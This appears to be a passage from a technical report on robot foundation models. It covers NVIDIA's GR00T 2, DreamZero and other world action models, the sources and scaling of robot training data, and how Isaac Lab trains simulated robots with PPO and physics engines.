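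Ye and colleagues have made the most careful comparison so far. They collected about 500 hours of recordings in homes, shops, restaurants and offices on the AgiBot G1, a mobile Chinese robot with two arms and grippers that is unrelated to the Unitree G1. They trained DreamZero, N1.6 and π0.5 on these recordings for the same number of steps. They ran a second comparison on a single Franka arm with the public DROID dataset. The table shows their results beside those of Fast-WAM. The right-hand column gives the result of the better VLA, and each VLA was pretrained on other robot data.

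| Test | World action model | VLA |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot G1, trained tasks with new objects and places | DreamZero 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot G1, new tasks | DreamZero 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new tasks | DreamZero 49% | 33% |
| RoboTwin, trained tasks in simulation | Fast-WAM 91.8% | 79.8% |
| LIBERO, trained tasks in simulation | Fast-WAM 97.6% | 96.9% |

The first three rows measure average progress, and the last two count completed tasks. On the Franka arm's new tasks, with 40 attempts each, DreamZero succeeded 9 times (22.5%), N1.6 5 times (12.5%) and π0.5 3 times (7.5%). The VLAs also earned some of their partial credit by reaching for the nearest object regardless of the instruction.

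DreamZero's size does not explain its lead. Ye and colleagues trained VLAs of 5 and 14 billion parameters on the same deliberately varied AgiBot recordings as DreamZero, and both scored 0% on easy pick-and-place tasks. DreamZero scored 21% at the smaller size and 50% at the larger. The VLAs' failure to improve with size seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that a larger vision-language model makes a better VLA, but that test used LIBERO, whose demonstrations repeat the same few tasks. DreamZero did better with varied data, making 50% progress after 500 hours of varied recordings and 33% after 500 hours of repetitive ones.

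World action models lose most of their advantage when a robot has plenty of training data for one task. Ye and colleagues post-trained the models on 33 hours of shirt folding, 40 hours of table clearing and 12 hours of fruit packing. DreamZero was clearly better only at packing fruit, the task with the least data. Yuan and colleagues gave their models 60 hours of towel folding, and pretrained π0.5 beat every version of Fast-WAM in both success and speed. Without its earlier robot training, π0.5 did far worse than the Fast-WAM versions trained on video. Learning from video appears to replace much of the robot data that a VLA needs, which helps a laboratory with few recordings much more than a company with thousands of hours.

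DreamZero's failures came mostly from its video predictions. When it predicted a bad future, the robot carried it out. The remedy is therefore a better video model, and many companies are building those for reasons unrelated to robots. Two weaknesses may be harder to fix this way. DreamZero struggles with tasks that need precision finer than a centimeter, such as putting a key in a lock. Ye and colleagues also expect that robots with more joints will need more recordings of their own movements, because the mapping from video to movement becomes more complicated. They suspect that human-like hands may still work better, since so much video of human hands exists.

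### GR00T 2

GR00T 2 moves NVIDIA's main model line to this design. It predicts future images and actions in one diffusion transformer, as 易 explained. When a robot inserts a part into a slot, for example, the model predicts both the arm's path and what will happen when the part touches the slot. It builds on NVIDIA's own Cosmos video model instead of Wan, and NVIDIA pretrained GR00T 2 mostly on human video, more than 400,000 hours of it.

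NVIDIA's main test covered 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. With no demonstrations, GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts on average. One demonstration per task and some further training raised this to 71%, and five demonstrations raised it to 95%. Recording the five demonstrations took less than three minutes, and the training took about 30 minutes on one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, according to Antipov (2026), in *Купил RTX 5090, откинулся в кресле и смотришь, как андроид работает*.

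Docca also reported that, without demonstrations, the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks (80%) at least once. This is consistent with the 40% average success rate. The robot never completed ten of the tasks, and if every task had the same number of attempts, it completed the other 40 about half the time on average.

The result with five demonstrations is the more useful one for a customer. N1 needed at least 15 minutes of demonstrations per task to reach a lower average, though on different tasks and a different robot. The 50 tasks were new to the robot but not necessarily to the model, since people or other robots may have done similar things in the pretraining data. The tasks were also short. Five demonstrations took under three minutes, an average of less than 36 seconds each, so the 95% cannot be assumed to hold for long jobs such as RoboTTT's five-minute assembly.

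X-Adapt is NVIDIA's name for learning a task entirely from demonstrations with a different body. In one test, a robot with two five-fingered hands learned to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper. The only demonstrations of the task came from people, and the robot succeeded 65% of the time. In another, a YAM arm assembled a toy dump truck in 60% of attempts after people demonstrated the task with a handheld gripper and no robot. As 易 pointed out, the target robot still needs general movement data of its own, which one would expect from the two-factor formula. A model can learn how wet paper settles into a funnel from video of people, but it needs recordings from the robot to learn which joint commands move the robot's fingers that way.

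These transfers go further than DreamZero's, which raised partial progress on new tasks to a little over half. They are still far from dependable, failing with one filter in three.

In a separate experiment from the one with the YAM arm, NVIDIA tested finer work with the Sharpa hands of its reference humanoid. The hands installed memory modules for NVIDIA's GB300 servers in 85% of attempts and built a toy truck in 65%. Further training by reinforcement learning brought success rates on three precise insertion tasks to between 88% and 96%. DreamZero was weak at this kind of work, so trial and error seems to add precision that demonstrations alone do not.

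### GR00T 2 Turbo on a humanoid

GR00T 2 Turbo has 2 billion parameters, a seventh as many as DreamZero, and runs entirely on the Unitree G1's own computer. Unlike a model that needs a data center, it can keep the robot moving when the network connection fails. Each prediction takes about 124 milliseconds on the G1, slightly less than DreamZero-Flash takes on two server chips.

The G1 handed out popcorn successfully in all 48 trials and cleared assorted objects from a table with 93% success. The popcorn result is good for a humanoid, but a robot that fails about 6% of the time would still succeed in 48 straight trials about one time in twenty.

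Popcorn and table clearing are also much narrower than the 50-task test. Ye and colleagues found that smaller video models more often predicted impossible events, and that these errors carried over into the robot's movements. Their 5-billion-parameter version made less than half the progress of the 14-billion one. NVIDIA may have avoided this problem in Turbo by training on far more data, but two tasks are too few to establish that. The small model on board may not learn new jobs as readily as the full one.

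### Long runs and real workplaces

NVIDIA chose the tasks for these tests and ran a limited number of attempts. Antipov cautioned that the percentages come from particular experiments and do not prove that the model would be reliable in an arbitrary home. 易 made the same point about factories, where neither GR00T 2 nor any other general-purpose model has yet shown that it can work stably for long periods. The closest thing to an endurance test was assembling three toys, with 100 attempts at each, and GR00T 2 did much better when a reasoning model supervised it than it did alone.

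The 95% success rate would also be harder to accept in a factory than in a laboratory. If a task takes 30 seconds, a robot working without pause attempts it 960 times in an eight-hour shift. At 95% success it fails 48 times, or once every ten minutes, and somebody has to pick up the part or restart the line. The published percentages don't distinguish a harmless miss, after which the robot can try again, from a failure that damages the part.

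Some of the missing evidence may come from NVIDIA's partners. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server production, Siemens is evaluating it for several industrial uses, and Nexuni is testing it on laundry. Docca listed these trials but gave no success rates, running hours or counts of human interventions.

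## Where the training data come from

Robot developers had nothing like the vast store of online text that developers of language models started with. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so almost any page can serve as an example. A robot policy needs images paired with the movements a body made at the same moment, and those pairs exist only if someone has recorded them. This shortage explains why NVIDIA pretrained GR00T 2 mostly on video of people, and why the company stresses how few demonstrations the model needs afterwards.

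### The 100,000-year gap

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the shortage. By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read or look at all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. He took the conversion from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The order of magnitude is right for text. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would get through about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years, which is roughly the amount of text used to train a large language model in 2024.

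The largest set of teleoperated recordings that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data. Many robots and operators had collected it in a little less than a year. At that rate, collecting a set as large as those used to train chatbots would take 100,000 years.

Collections have grown since then. The table converts the sizes of several to years of continuous recording, including the human video used to train Dyna-2, a world action model from the American company Dyna Robotics.

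| Collection | Years | Includes robot commands |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images behind a large AI model | 100,000 | No |
| All video on YouTube | 35,000 | No |
| Human video behind Dyna-2 | 114 | No |
| Human video behind GR00T 2 | 46 | No |
| Parcel sorting by Ambi Robotics' machines | 22 | Yes |
| Teleoperation behind GR00T 2 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Largest teleoperated set known to Goldberg in 2025 | 1 | Yes |

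The 100,000-year estimate is for matching a chatbot's training data, and a useful robot may need far less, because GR00T and the π models start from networks already trained on internet data. Hours are also a crude measure because they don't capture variety. *Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the recordings in five public robot datasets repeat the same tasks, and limited how many recordings of each task its model was trained on. DreamZero also learned more from 500 hours of varied data than from 500 hours of repetitive data.

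Roboticists disagree about whether to collect more data or rely on conventional engineering, and a companion article to Goldberg's, by roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich, set out the debate. According to The Robot Report, Jensen Huang and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expect the data-heavy approach behind chatbots to give humanoids the skills of factory workers and even surgeons within a few years.

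Goldberg expects learned models to win in the end, but he would first put robots to work using conventional engineering wherever they must be reliable, and have them record data as they work. Ambi's machines gathered their 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a stake in the argument, but the arithmetic supports it. Ten thousand humanoids working eight hours a day would record about 3,300 years of data every year. However, nobody will run ten thousand humanoids until they are useful, and sorting parcels teaches a robot little about working in kitchens.

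### Teleoperation and handheld grippers

Teleoperation produces the most directly usable data, because the recordings come from the same body that will later do the job and need no conversion. It is also the most expensive source, because each hour of data takes up a robot and a trained person for an hour or more. According to a summary of a 2025 talk from the conference organizer AI Engineer, nobody reaches the limit of 24 hours per robot per day, since both the robot and the operator need downtime. Operators also work more slowly than with bare hands and usually can't feel what the robot is touching.

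People can also record demonstrations without a robot, using a handheld gripper like the robot's with a camera on it. When a person uses it to put a cup in the sink, the recording contains the gripper's path, how far it opened and what its camera saw. If the robot has the same gripper and camera, its images look nearly the same when it does the task. The recording lacks the arm's joint angles, so a person may move the gripper along a path that the robot's arm can't follow. It also doesn't show how to use five fingers. GR00T 2's pretraining data include about 10,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings, according to 易, along with 23,500 hours of teleoperation and 403,000 hours of egocentric human video.

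### Recovering hand motion from video

People can wear a camera while doing work they would do anyway, so egocentric video can be collected without a robot or an operator. But ordinary video doesn't record how the hands moved in three dimensions. *EgoDex* (2025) addresses this with a dataset of 829 hours and 338,000 demonstrations of tabletop tasks, recorded by people wearing Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracked every finger joint. Most video comes from simpler cameras, so software has to estimate the motion afterwards. Goldberg did not expect anyone to find an accurate way to do this in the foreseeable future.

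Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, accepted inaccurate estimates and relied on quantity. EgoScale is the NVIDIA project that supplied the human video for N1.7. Its 20,854 hours cover 9,869 places and 6,015 tasks, and shops take up a larger share than homes. For each frame, one program estimates how the camera has moved through the room, and another locates 21 points on each hand relative to the camera. Combining the two gives the wrist's position and orientation in the room:

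W_t = T_t · H_t

Here H_t is the wrist as seen from the camera at time t, and T_t is the camera's own position and orientation. Suppose a hand is 40 centimeters in front of the camera at first and 50 centimeters a moment later, while the person leans forward by 10. The picture alone suggests that the hand moved 10 centimeters, but it moved 20. The model then learns to predict the wrist's motion since the start of the action chunk,

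ΔW_t = W_0⁻¹ · W_t

which means the same thing for a person and for a robot arm, wherever either happens to stand.

Fingers need another step, called retargeting. A program searches for the robot hand's joint angles that best reproduce the 21 points without bending any joint past its limit. Zheng and colleagues used the Sharpa hand. When they trained on wrist motion alone, the robot gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Predicting fingertip positions instead of joint angles worked on some tasks, but small errors led to impossible finger postures.

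The video doesn't include robot joint positions, so a learned placeholder stands in for them, and it doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed. Better estimation software helps recover the information the video does contain. NVIDIA has released EgoHand, a model that reconstructs hand motion in 3D, and developers downloaded it more than 40,000 times in its first two weeks, Docca reported.

Zheng and colleagues also needed a small dataset to connect human and robot movements. They recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of a teleoperated robot doing the same 344 tabletop tasks, with cameras in matching positions. A model trained on both the large collection and this smaller dataset could then learn a new task from a single robot demonstration. It folded shirts with 88% success and unscrewed water bottles with 55%, and versions that skipped either training stage failed. Each new task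 also used 100 recordings of people doing it, or 100 for each type of bottle, so the method saves robot time more than human effort.

Human video also helps robots handle unfamiliar objects. After NVIDIA post-trained N1.5 on human videos that included objects new to the GR-1 robot, its success rate with those objects rose from 15% to 55%.

### Multiplying demonstrations in a simulator

A simulator records everything a policy needs, including joint positions and images, and it runs many robots at once. It still needs someone or something to show the simulated robot what to do. MimicGen, a method that researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Texas at Austin published in 2023, turns a few demonstrations into many. GR00T-Mimic is NVIDIA's workflow based on it. For the cup, it would go like this:

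1. A person drives a simulated robot through the task a few times.
2. Software cuts each recording into pieces that concern one object each, such as grasping the cup and lowering it into the sink.
3. The simulator sets up a new scene with the cup and sink in other places. Software shifts and turns each piece of the hand's path by the same amount as its object.
4. Software joins the pieces with connecting movements, and the simulated robot carries out the whole path.
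5. If the cup ends up in the sink, the new demonstration goes into the training set. Otherwise the software discards it.

The third step is a single multiplication for each point on the path:

hand_new = cup_new · cup_old⁻¹ · hand_old

If the cup has moved 12 centimeters to the left, every position in the grasp shifts by the same amount. A version for two-handed robots splits each arm's path into segments separately and makes one arm wait for the other when they have to cooperate.

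For N1, NVIDIA produced more than 750,000 demonstrations this way in 11 hours. It equated them to 6,500 hours of human demonstration, or nine continuous months, and reported that adding them to real data improved performance by 40% over real data alone. The 40% is a headline figure from the company that sells the chips for this work, and it doesn't show which tasks improved.

The method rearranges what the person did but adds no new way of doing the task. If the person always picked up the cup by its handle in the original demonstrations, the robot will do the same in all 750,000 copies. The simulator's contact physics also limits the copies. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulated data are still a minority of what NVIDIA uses. According to the company, N1.7 trained on about 8,000 hours of simulated data and 32,000 hours of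 data from real robots and people. A newer NVIDIA workflow, Video to Data, removes the need for a teleoperator by turning videos of people into simulated demonstrations.

### Generating demonstrations as video

DreamGen, another NVIDIA method, uses a video generator instead of a simulator to produce training examples. It runs the generator before training the policy, whereas DreamZero runs one inside the policy.

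The developers first fine-tune a video generator on teleoperated recordings of the target robot, so that it learns what the robot looks like and how its arms move. They then give it a still image from the robot's camera and an instruction, such as "pour the water into the cup", and it generates a video that starts from that image and shows the robot pouring. The video doesn't include joint positions, so a second network, an inverse dynamics model, infers the movements from pairs of frames. The policy then trains on the labeled videos, with or without real recordings.

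*GR00T N1* describes an early version, in which NVIDIA expanded 88 hours of teleoperation into 827 hours of generated video. Adding that video raised success rates by 4 to 9 percentage points on simulated kitchen tasks, depending on the number of real demonstrations, and by about 6 points across eight tasks on the real GR-1. These gains are modest given the computing required. Generating the video took about 105,000 hours of chip time, or 127 for each hour of video.

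DreamGen helped more with actions that the robot had never performed. NVIDIA had recordings of a GR-1 only picking things up and putting them down, and generated videos of it pouring, wiping and opening things. Success on new actions rose from 11.2% to 43.2% in a familiar room, and from 0% to 28.5% in unfamiliar ones. NVIDIA used the same method to make the synthetic videos that taught N1.5 its new actions.

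The gain seems to come mostly from variety, since the generator was trained on video of people pouring and wiping in many places. But it can also produce video of water passing through the side of a cup, and the labeling network will still assign joint movements to it. The labels are least reliable for motions unlike any in the robot's own recordings, which are the motions developers most want.

Zhou and colleagues used image and video generators to turn 74,200 robot recordings into videos of human hands doing the same tasks, then trained a policy on the paired recordings and videos. When shown a human video of a task it had not been trained on, the policy succeeded 47.0% of the time across seven simulated tasks, 29.5 percentage points above the best comparable model.

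### What happens as the human video grows

Zheng and colleagues pretrained the same VLA on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They left out the bridge recordings and post-trained each version on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, usually 100 for each. The robot had to roll up a shirt, separate a single card from a deck, move fruit with tongs, unscrew bottle caps and transfer liquid with a syringe. Average task completion, which gives credit for partial progress, rose with each increase in data, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

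Other groups have found the same trend. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) compares five versions of a model trained on between 0 and 7,831 hours of human video, with the same robot data and the same number of training steps. On four real tasks, with 20 trials each, both partial progress and full success improved with every increase in video. The first quarter of the video helped considerably, and the gains had not leveled off at 7,831 hours.

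NVIDIA repeated the experiment at a larger scale for GR00T 2. Progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of human video increased. The source gives only these end points, so it is unclear how much of the gain came early.

Dyna Robotics tested the widest range, training models on 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours of data. According to gmagazine, the error in predicting human motion fell predictably as the hours increased, and the same pattern held on recordings from robots that the models had not trained on. The company also found evidence that learning to predict video drives this transfer, which fits the drop in Fast-WAM's performance when its developers removed video from training. Dyna has not announced plans to release the model, so outsiders can't test the claim on their own robots.

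The most useful check is *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which is independent of all these companies. It kept the robot data fixed and varied the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. Robot recordings made up a quarter of the training examples every time. The study tested both a VLA with a GR00T-type action network and a world action model.

| Change from 1% to 100% of the human video | VLA | World action model |
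|---|---|---|
| Error in wrist position, real robot recordings | −20.2% | −18.8% |
| Error in wrist position, simulated recordings | −14.6% | −9.6% |
| Success on simulated kitchen tasks | 38.3% to 43.8% | 39.6% to 45.4% |

A hundredfold increase in human video raised success rates by five or six points. Each success rate comes from 240 trials, so the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, and neither gain would be convincing on its own. Predictions of wrist rotation and of the fingertips did not consistently improve. Yuan, Guo and colleagues suspect that errors in the estimated hand poses obscure small finger movements, and that human and robot fingers have to adjust differently once they touch something.

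This seems to contradict the EgoScale result, where fine finger work improved greatly, but two differences between the studies could explain it. The amount of human video in EgoStudy falls between the two smallest amounts tested in EgoScale. EgoStudy's models also predicted fingertip positions, which Zheng and colleagues had found less reliable than joint angles. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

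The choice of video also mattered. Yuan, Guo and colleagues discarded clips with poor tracking or no complete action, which left about a tenth of their roughly 18,000 hours of raw video. Training on EgoDex alone gave 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist error of training on a mixture of sources with a similar number of hours, although the robot supervision also differed. The hours that different companies announce are therefore hard to compare, because one company may count raw footage and another's filter may discard nine-tenths of it.

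Developers can also get more from the same footage. In *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict one person's demonstration of a task from another person's demonstration of the same task in a different place. The background no longer helps with the prediction, so the model has to attend to the hands and the object. After post-training on robot data, the success rate on a simulated benchmark rose from 40.9% to 68.3% with one video model and from 59.8% to 77.7% with a newer one.

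### What a scaling law can predict

A scaling law is a formula fitted to results at several sizes of training set. Zheng and colleagues measured how far each of their models' predictions fell from the true hand motion in 2,000 videos kept out of training, and fitted

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

where L is the average squared error and D is the amount of human video. The fit is almost perfect, with an R² of 0.998 on five points. (They define D in hours, which must be a slip, because the formula would then give a negative error at 20,000 hours. With D in thousands of hours, it gives 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000.)

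The logarithm means that each doubling of the video removes the same amount of error, about 0.002. Zheng and colleagues saw no evidence of diminishing returns, which is true per doubling, but each additional hour helps less than the one before. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours reduced the error no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000 had, with ten times as much added video. The line reaches zero error at roughly 3 million hours, so it has to flatten before then, and Dyna's largest run is already within a factor of three of that point.

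Within the measured range, a company can use the law to estimate how much another 10,000 hours will reduce the error before paying for them. The error also tracked task completion closely across the five models, so developers can discard weak versions without testing each one on a robot for days.

The error doesn't reliably predict the success rate on a new job. If task completion kept rising at the EgoScale pace, it would reach 100% at about 170,000 hours of data. GR00T 2 had more than twice that much and made 70% progress on its 72 tasks. The tasks and models differ, so this doesn't refute the EgoScale curve, but a curve from one set of tasks can't forecast results on another. The error is also averaged over the whole movement, whereas plugging in a cable depends on the last few millimeters. EgoStudy's results show that the average can improve when the wrist gets better but the fingers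 do not.

The robot's body also matters. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists as open questions how far the trend extends and how much of the gain depends on a hand as human-like as Sharpa's. Zheng and colleagues partly answered these questions with a Unitree G1 that had three-fingered hands. Pretraining on human video raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks, but only after the model had also trained on some recordings from that robot.

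## How Isaac simulates robots for training

In reinforcement learning, a simulated robot produces its own training data, and its falls waste only computing time. A standard exercise in Isaac Lab is to teach a simulated Unitree G1 to walk at a commanded speed.

### One training step

The developer first describes one G1 and the ground under it in a scene file. The file uses OpenUSD, a 3D scene format from the film studio Pixar, and records each part's shape, mass, friction and appearance. Isaac Lab then copies the scene, often 4,096 times, into the memory of one graphics processor (GPU). It keeps the data in arrays with one row per robot, so a single operation can read the knee angles of all 4,096 robots.

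*Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the framework, sets out what happens in each step, which for a walking robot usually covers 20 milliseconds of simulated time:

1. The policy gives every robot a target for each joint.
2. A model of the motors converts the targets into torques, the turning forces on the joints.
3. The physics engine finds where the feet touch the ground, computes the forces and moves every body forward by a few milliseconds. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the 20 milliseconds are up.
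4. If the policy uses cameras, the renderer draws what each camera would see.
5. A program checks which robots have fallen or run out of time, and gives every robot its reward.
6. The robots that fell go back to a starting position, while the others carry on.
7. The policy receives the new sensor readings.

After perhaps 24 of these steps, the computer has about 98,000 examples of what a robot sensed, what it did and what reward followed. It then updates the policy once and starts collecting again.

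All of this data can stay on the GPU. In older setups, the computer's main processor (CPU) ran the physics and the GPU trained the network, so data had to move between them at every step. Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) moved both jobs onto the GPU in *Isaac Gym*, NVIDIA's earlier simulator, and reported that training ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. Isaac Lab is the successor to Isaac Gym.

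### A reward for walking

The developer has to express "walk properly" as a number. A simple reward for each step might be

reward = exp(−(v − v*)² / 0.25) − 0.2·effort − 0.2·jerk − 100·fall

where v* is the commanded speed and v the actual speed, both in metres per second. Effort and jerkiness run from 0 to 1, and "fall" is 1 in the step when the robot falls and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the command is 1 m/s and the robot reaches 0.8 m/s. It gets 0.85 for speed and loses 0.16 for an effort of 0.5 and a jerkiness of 0.3, for a total of 0.69. A robot that stands still with an effort of 0.1 gets 0.02 for speed and loses 0.02 for effort, for a total of 0.

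The weights matter as much as the terms. If the developer raises the effort weight from 0.2 to 2, the walking robot scores −0.21 per step and the motionless one −0.18, so training produces a robot that stands still. If the developer forgets the fall penalty, a robot that throws itself forward can collect up to 25 points in the half second before it lands, which is more than it would ever get for standing. With the penalty, the dive scores −75 at best. Developers usually find such mistakes by watching the robots, and several rounds of changes are normal.

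### How PPO improves the policy

Isaac Lab usually trains policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. During training, the policy gives an average and a spread for each joint's target, and the computer draws a random value from that distribution. PPO then makes the values that work out better more likely.

To tell which actions were better, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the total reward that will follow from each situation. The advantage A is the total reward that followed an action minus the critic's prediction. If A is +2, the action led to two more points of reward than predicted.

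PPO also tracks how much the update has changed the probability of each action:

r = π_new(action | observation) / π_old(action | observation)

The update then adjusts the network to maximize the average, over all the examples, of

min( r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. For an action with an advantage of +2, the expression grows from 2.0 at r = 1 to 2.4 at r = 1.2 and then stops growing, so the update has no reason to make the action more than 20% likelier. For an action with an advantage of −2, the gain stops once r has fallen to 0.8. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the bad action has become likelier, with r at 1.5, the expression is −3.0 instead of the clipped −2.4, and the pressure to correct it remains.

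The limit exists because the old policy collected the examples. A policy that changes a lot will put the robots in situations that the examples don't cover. The robots may all fall over at once, and the next batch will then contain little except falls.

PPO uses each batch of data for a few passes and then discards it. This would waste a lot of data on a real robot, but a simulator produces new data quickly. The results also depend on chance and on the training settings, particularly for robots with many joints. Isaac Lab therefore offers population-based training, which does several runs with different settings in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Eight such runs, each on one or two GPUs, learned to move an object into a chosen position and orientation with a robot hand in about 16 hours.

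### What thousands of copies buy

If a simulator produces 100,000 robot steps a second and each simulated second takes 50 steps, it generates 2,000 seconds of experience every second, or about 5.5 years a day. The measured figures are close to this. Isaac Lab's *Performance Benchmarks* page gives these speeds for a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, with PhysX as the physics engine:

| Task | Copies | Steps per second, simulation only | Steps per second, with training |
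|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4,096 | 1,100,000 | 510,000 |
| The same, with a color camera | 1,024 | 50,000 | 32,000 |
| Unitree G1 walking on rough ground | 4,096 | 94,000 | 82,000 |
| Robot hand turning a cube | 8,192 | 200,000 | 170,000 |

At 82,000 steps a second across 4,096 simulated copies, the G1 gathers about 4.5 years of walking a day. A run of 3,000 updates, each using 24 steps per copy, would take an hour and cover 68 days of walking. The gain comes entirely from running so many copies at once, since each takes only 20 steps a second and walks at less than half of real-time speed.

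Simulation speed rises almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. Sixteen L40 server cards reached 960,000 steps a second on the same G1 task, 15.5 times the speed of one card, or about 53 years of experience a day. At that rate they could produce the 100,000 years of data in Goldberg's gap in a little over five years, but only as recordings of a G1 walking. *Isaac Lab* reports that, with eight RTX Pro 6000 cards and 16,384 simulated copies, an arm with a multi-fingered hand practised grasping at more than 900,000 steps a second, and a simpler arm practised opening a drawer at more than 1.6 million.

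The amount of computation in a step varies by task, as the table shows. The cart-pole simulation ran 12 times as fast as the G1 simulation because the cart-pole has very few joints and no feet to collide with the ground. The CPU can also limit speed. NVIDIA found that a desktop with one GeForce 5090 came close to the speed of a server with two RTX Pro 6000 cards on the drawer task, largely because the desktop's CPU was faster and parts of PhysX still depended on the CPU.

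### What cameras cost

Adding a camera to the cart-pole task cut the simulation speed by a factor of 22. The version with the camera also needed five times as much graphics memory to run a quarter as many copies of the task.

The slowdown would be smaller for a humanoid, because its physics already takes longer. Judging from the cart-pole figures, rendering adds about 19 microseconds per robot step, while the G1's physics takes about 11. If rendering took as long for the G1, its simulation would slow from 94,000 to roughly 34,000 steps a second, a little over a third of its original speed. This is a rough estimate, since larger images and more detailed scenes take longer to render.

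Even this speed depends on Isaac Lab's tiled camera, which draws all the views as tiles of one large picture. This lets a single graphics card handle several thousand cameras, with a slight loss of realism. When each camera had its own rendering process, a card with 96 gigabytes of memory ran out of space above 48 cameras.

Rendering camera images is slow, so many developers avoid it for as much of training as they can. In NVIDIA's walking tests, the simulated G1 received a grid of ground heights around it, with points 10 centimeters apart, which takes far less time to compute than an image. For handling objects, a common method is to train a "teacher" policy that gets the exact position of every object from the simulator. A "student" policy with cameras then learns to copy the teacher, so only this second stage needs rendering.

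### What a physics engine approximates

A physics engine advances a simulation in small time steps. NVIDIA's sample settings for training an arm to lift a cube with Newton, its newer engine, use 240 steps per simulated second. A hand moving at one metre per second travels about 4 millimetres in each step, so the engine has to start checking for a collision before the surfaces meet.

Physics engines treat most objects as perfectly rigid. At each time step, a solver searches for forces that keep objects from passing through each other, stopping after a set number of attempts. Fewer attempts make the simulation faster but let objects sink into each other or jitter. Engines also often apply contact forces at only a few points. If two rigid fingertips each hold a cup at one point, the cup can swing freely around the line between them, whereas real fingertips flatten and resist the twist. The Newton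 engine offers a slower alternative that spreads pressure over a patch of surface. It can also represent a part by a grid of distances to its surface, which captures the holes and hooks of a connector better than a simplified outline.

The usual rule for friction, named after the physicist Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, is that a surface can resist sliding with a force of up to μ times the force pressing on it. To hold a cup weighing 4 newtons between two fingers with μ = 0.5, each finger must press with 4 newtons. If the real μ is 0.4, that grip can hold only 3.2 newtons and the cup slips. μ depends on whether the cup is wet, and nobody measures it for every cup.

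**Joints and motors.** A joint's controller usually works like a spring with a damper:

torque = k·(target angle − actual angle) − d·(joint speed)

where k sets how stiff the joint is and d how strongly it resists fast movement. On a real robot, friction in the gears uses up part of this torque, and friction is often highest just before a joint starts to move. PhysX can now imitate that, and it can also lower a motor's maximum torque as its speed rises, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Isaac Sim 5.0. Isaac Lab can add the delay between a command and the motor's response, or replace the whole formula with a small network trained on recordings from the real motor. A simulated G1 with perfect motors may learn a gait that the real one isn't strong enough to perform, which is why the choice of motor model matters so much when a policy moves to a real robot.

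**Cloth and cables** have no fixed shape, so the engine has to track many points on each one. Newton represents a cable as a chain of short pieces that resist stretching and bending. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* includes sample code for a robot handling a cable 6 millimetres thick. One solver moves the robot, another moves the cable, and each passes its forces to the other. The cable's pull reaches the robot one time step late, which matters little for a loose cable but could make the simulation unstable if the cable is stiff and pulled tight.

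### PhysX, Newton and Isaac Lab 3.0

PhysX is NVIDIA's open-source physics engine. It handles rigid robots well and can also simulate cloth and soft objects. Developers have to set masses and friction through the CPU, which slows training when they vary those values across simulated copies.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organization that hosts open-source software, manages Newton. The company Lightwheel and the Toyota Research Institute contribute alongside NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research. Newton is less a single engine than a common frame for several solvers, and developers can choose one or combine them:

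- MuJoCo Warp, from Google DeepMind, simulates rigid robots. It is a GPU version of MuJoCo, an engine that researchers have used for more than a decade.
- Kamino, from Disney Research, handles legs and hands whose rods form closed loops. Disney used it to train its walking Olaf robot, which learned to limit its own heat and the noise of its impacts, NVIDIA reported.
- Two other solvers cover soft objects, such as cables and cloth, and loose ground, such as gravel.

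Newton is also differentiable, meaning it can calculate how a small change in a motor command would change the outcome. In principle, training could use that information to improve a policy directly instead of by random guessing, although PPO doesn't need it.

Newton is developing quickly. It came out as a test version in September 2025 and reached version 1.0 in March 2026. NVIDIA's *Release notes* for Isaac Sim 6.2 list version 1.6.1.

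Researchers can switch between the PhysX and Newton physics engines in Isaac Lab 3.0 without rewriting the task, the reward or the PPO code. This lets them train a policy in one engine and test it in the other, where it will probably fail if it has learned to exploit an error in the first. NVIDIA and ETH Zurich trained a four-legged ANYmal robot to walk in Newton, checked the policy in PhysX and then ran it on the real robot. Two engines can share the same error, though, so a policy that passes this check may still fail on a real robot.

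Version 3.0 also adds a library for post-training foundation models such as GR00T by reinforcement learning. Thousands of simulated robots start with GR00T's existing skills rather than random movements, and training with a reward improves the model on one job. According to Docca, the company MicroAGI is using GR00T 2 this way to teach a YAM arm to swap Ethernet cables.

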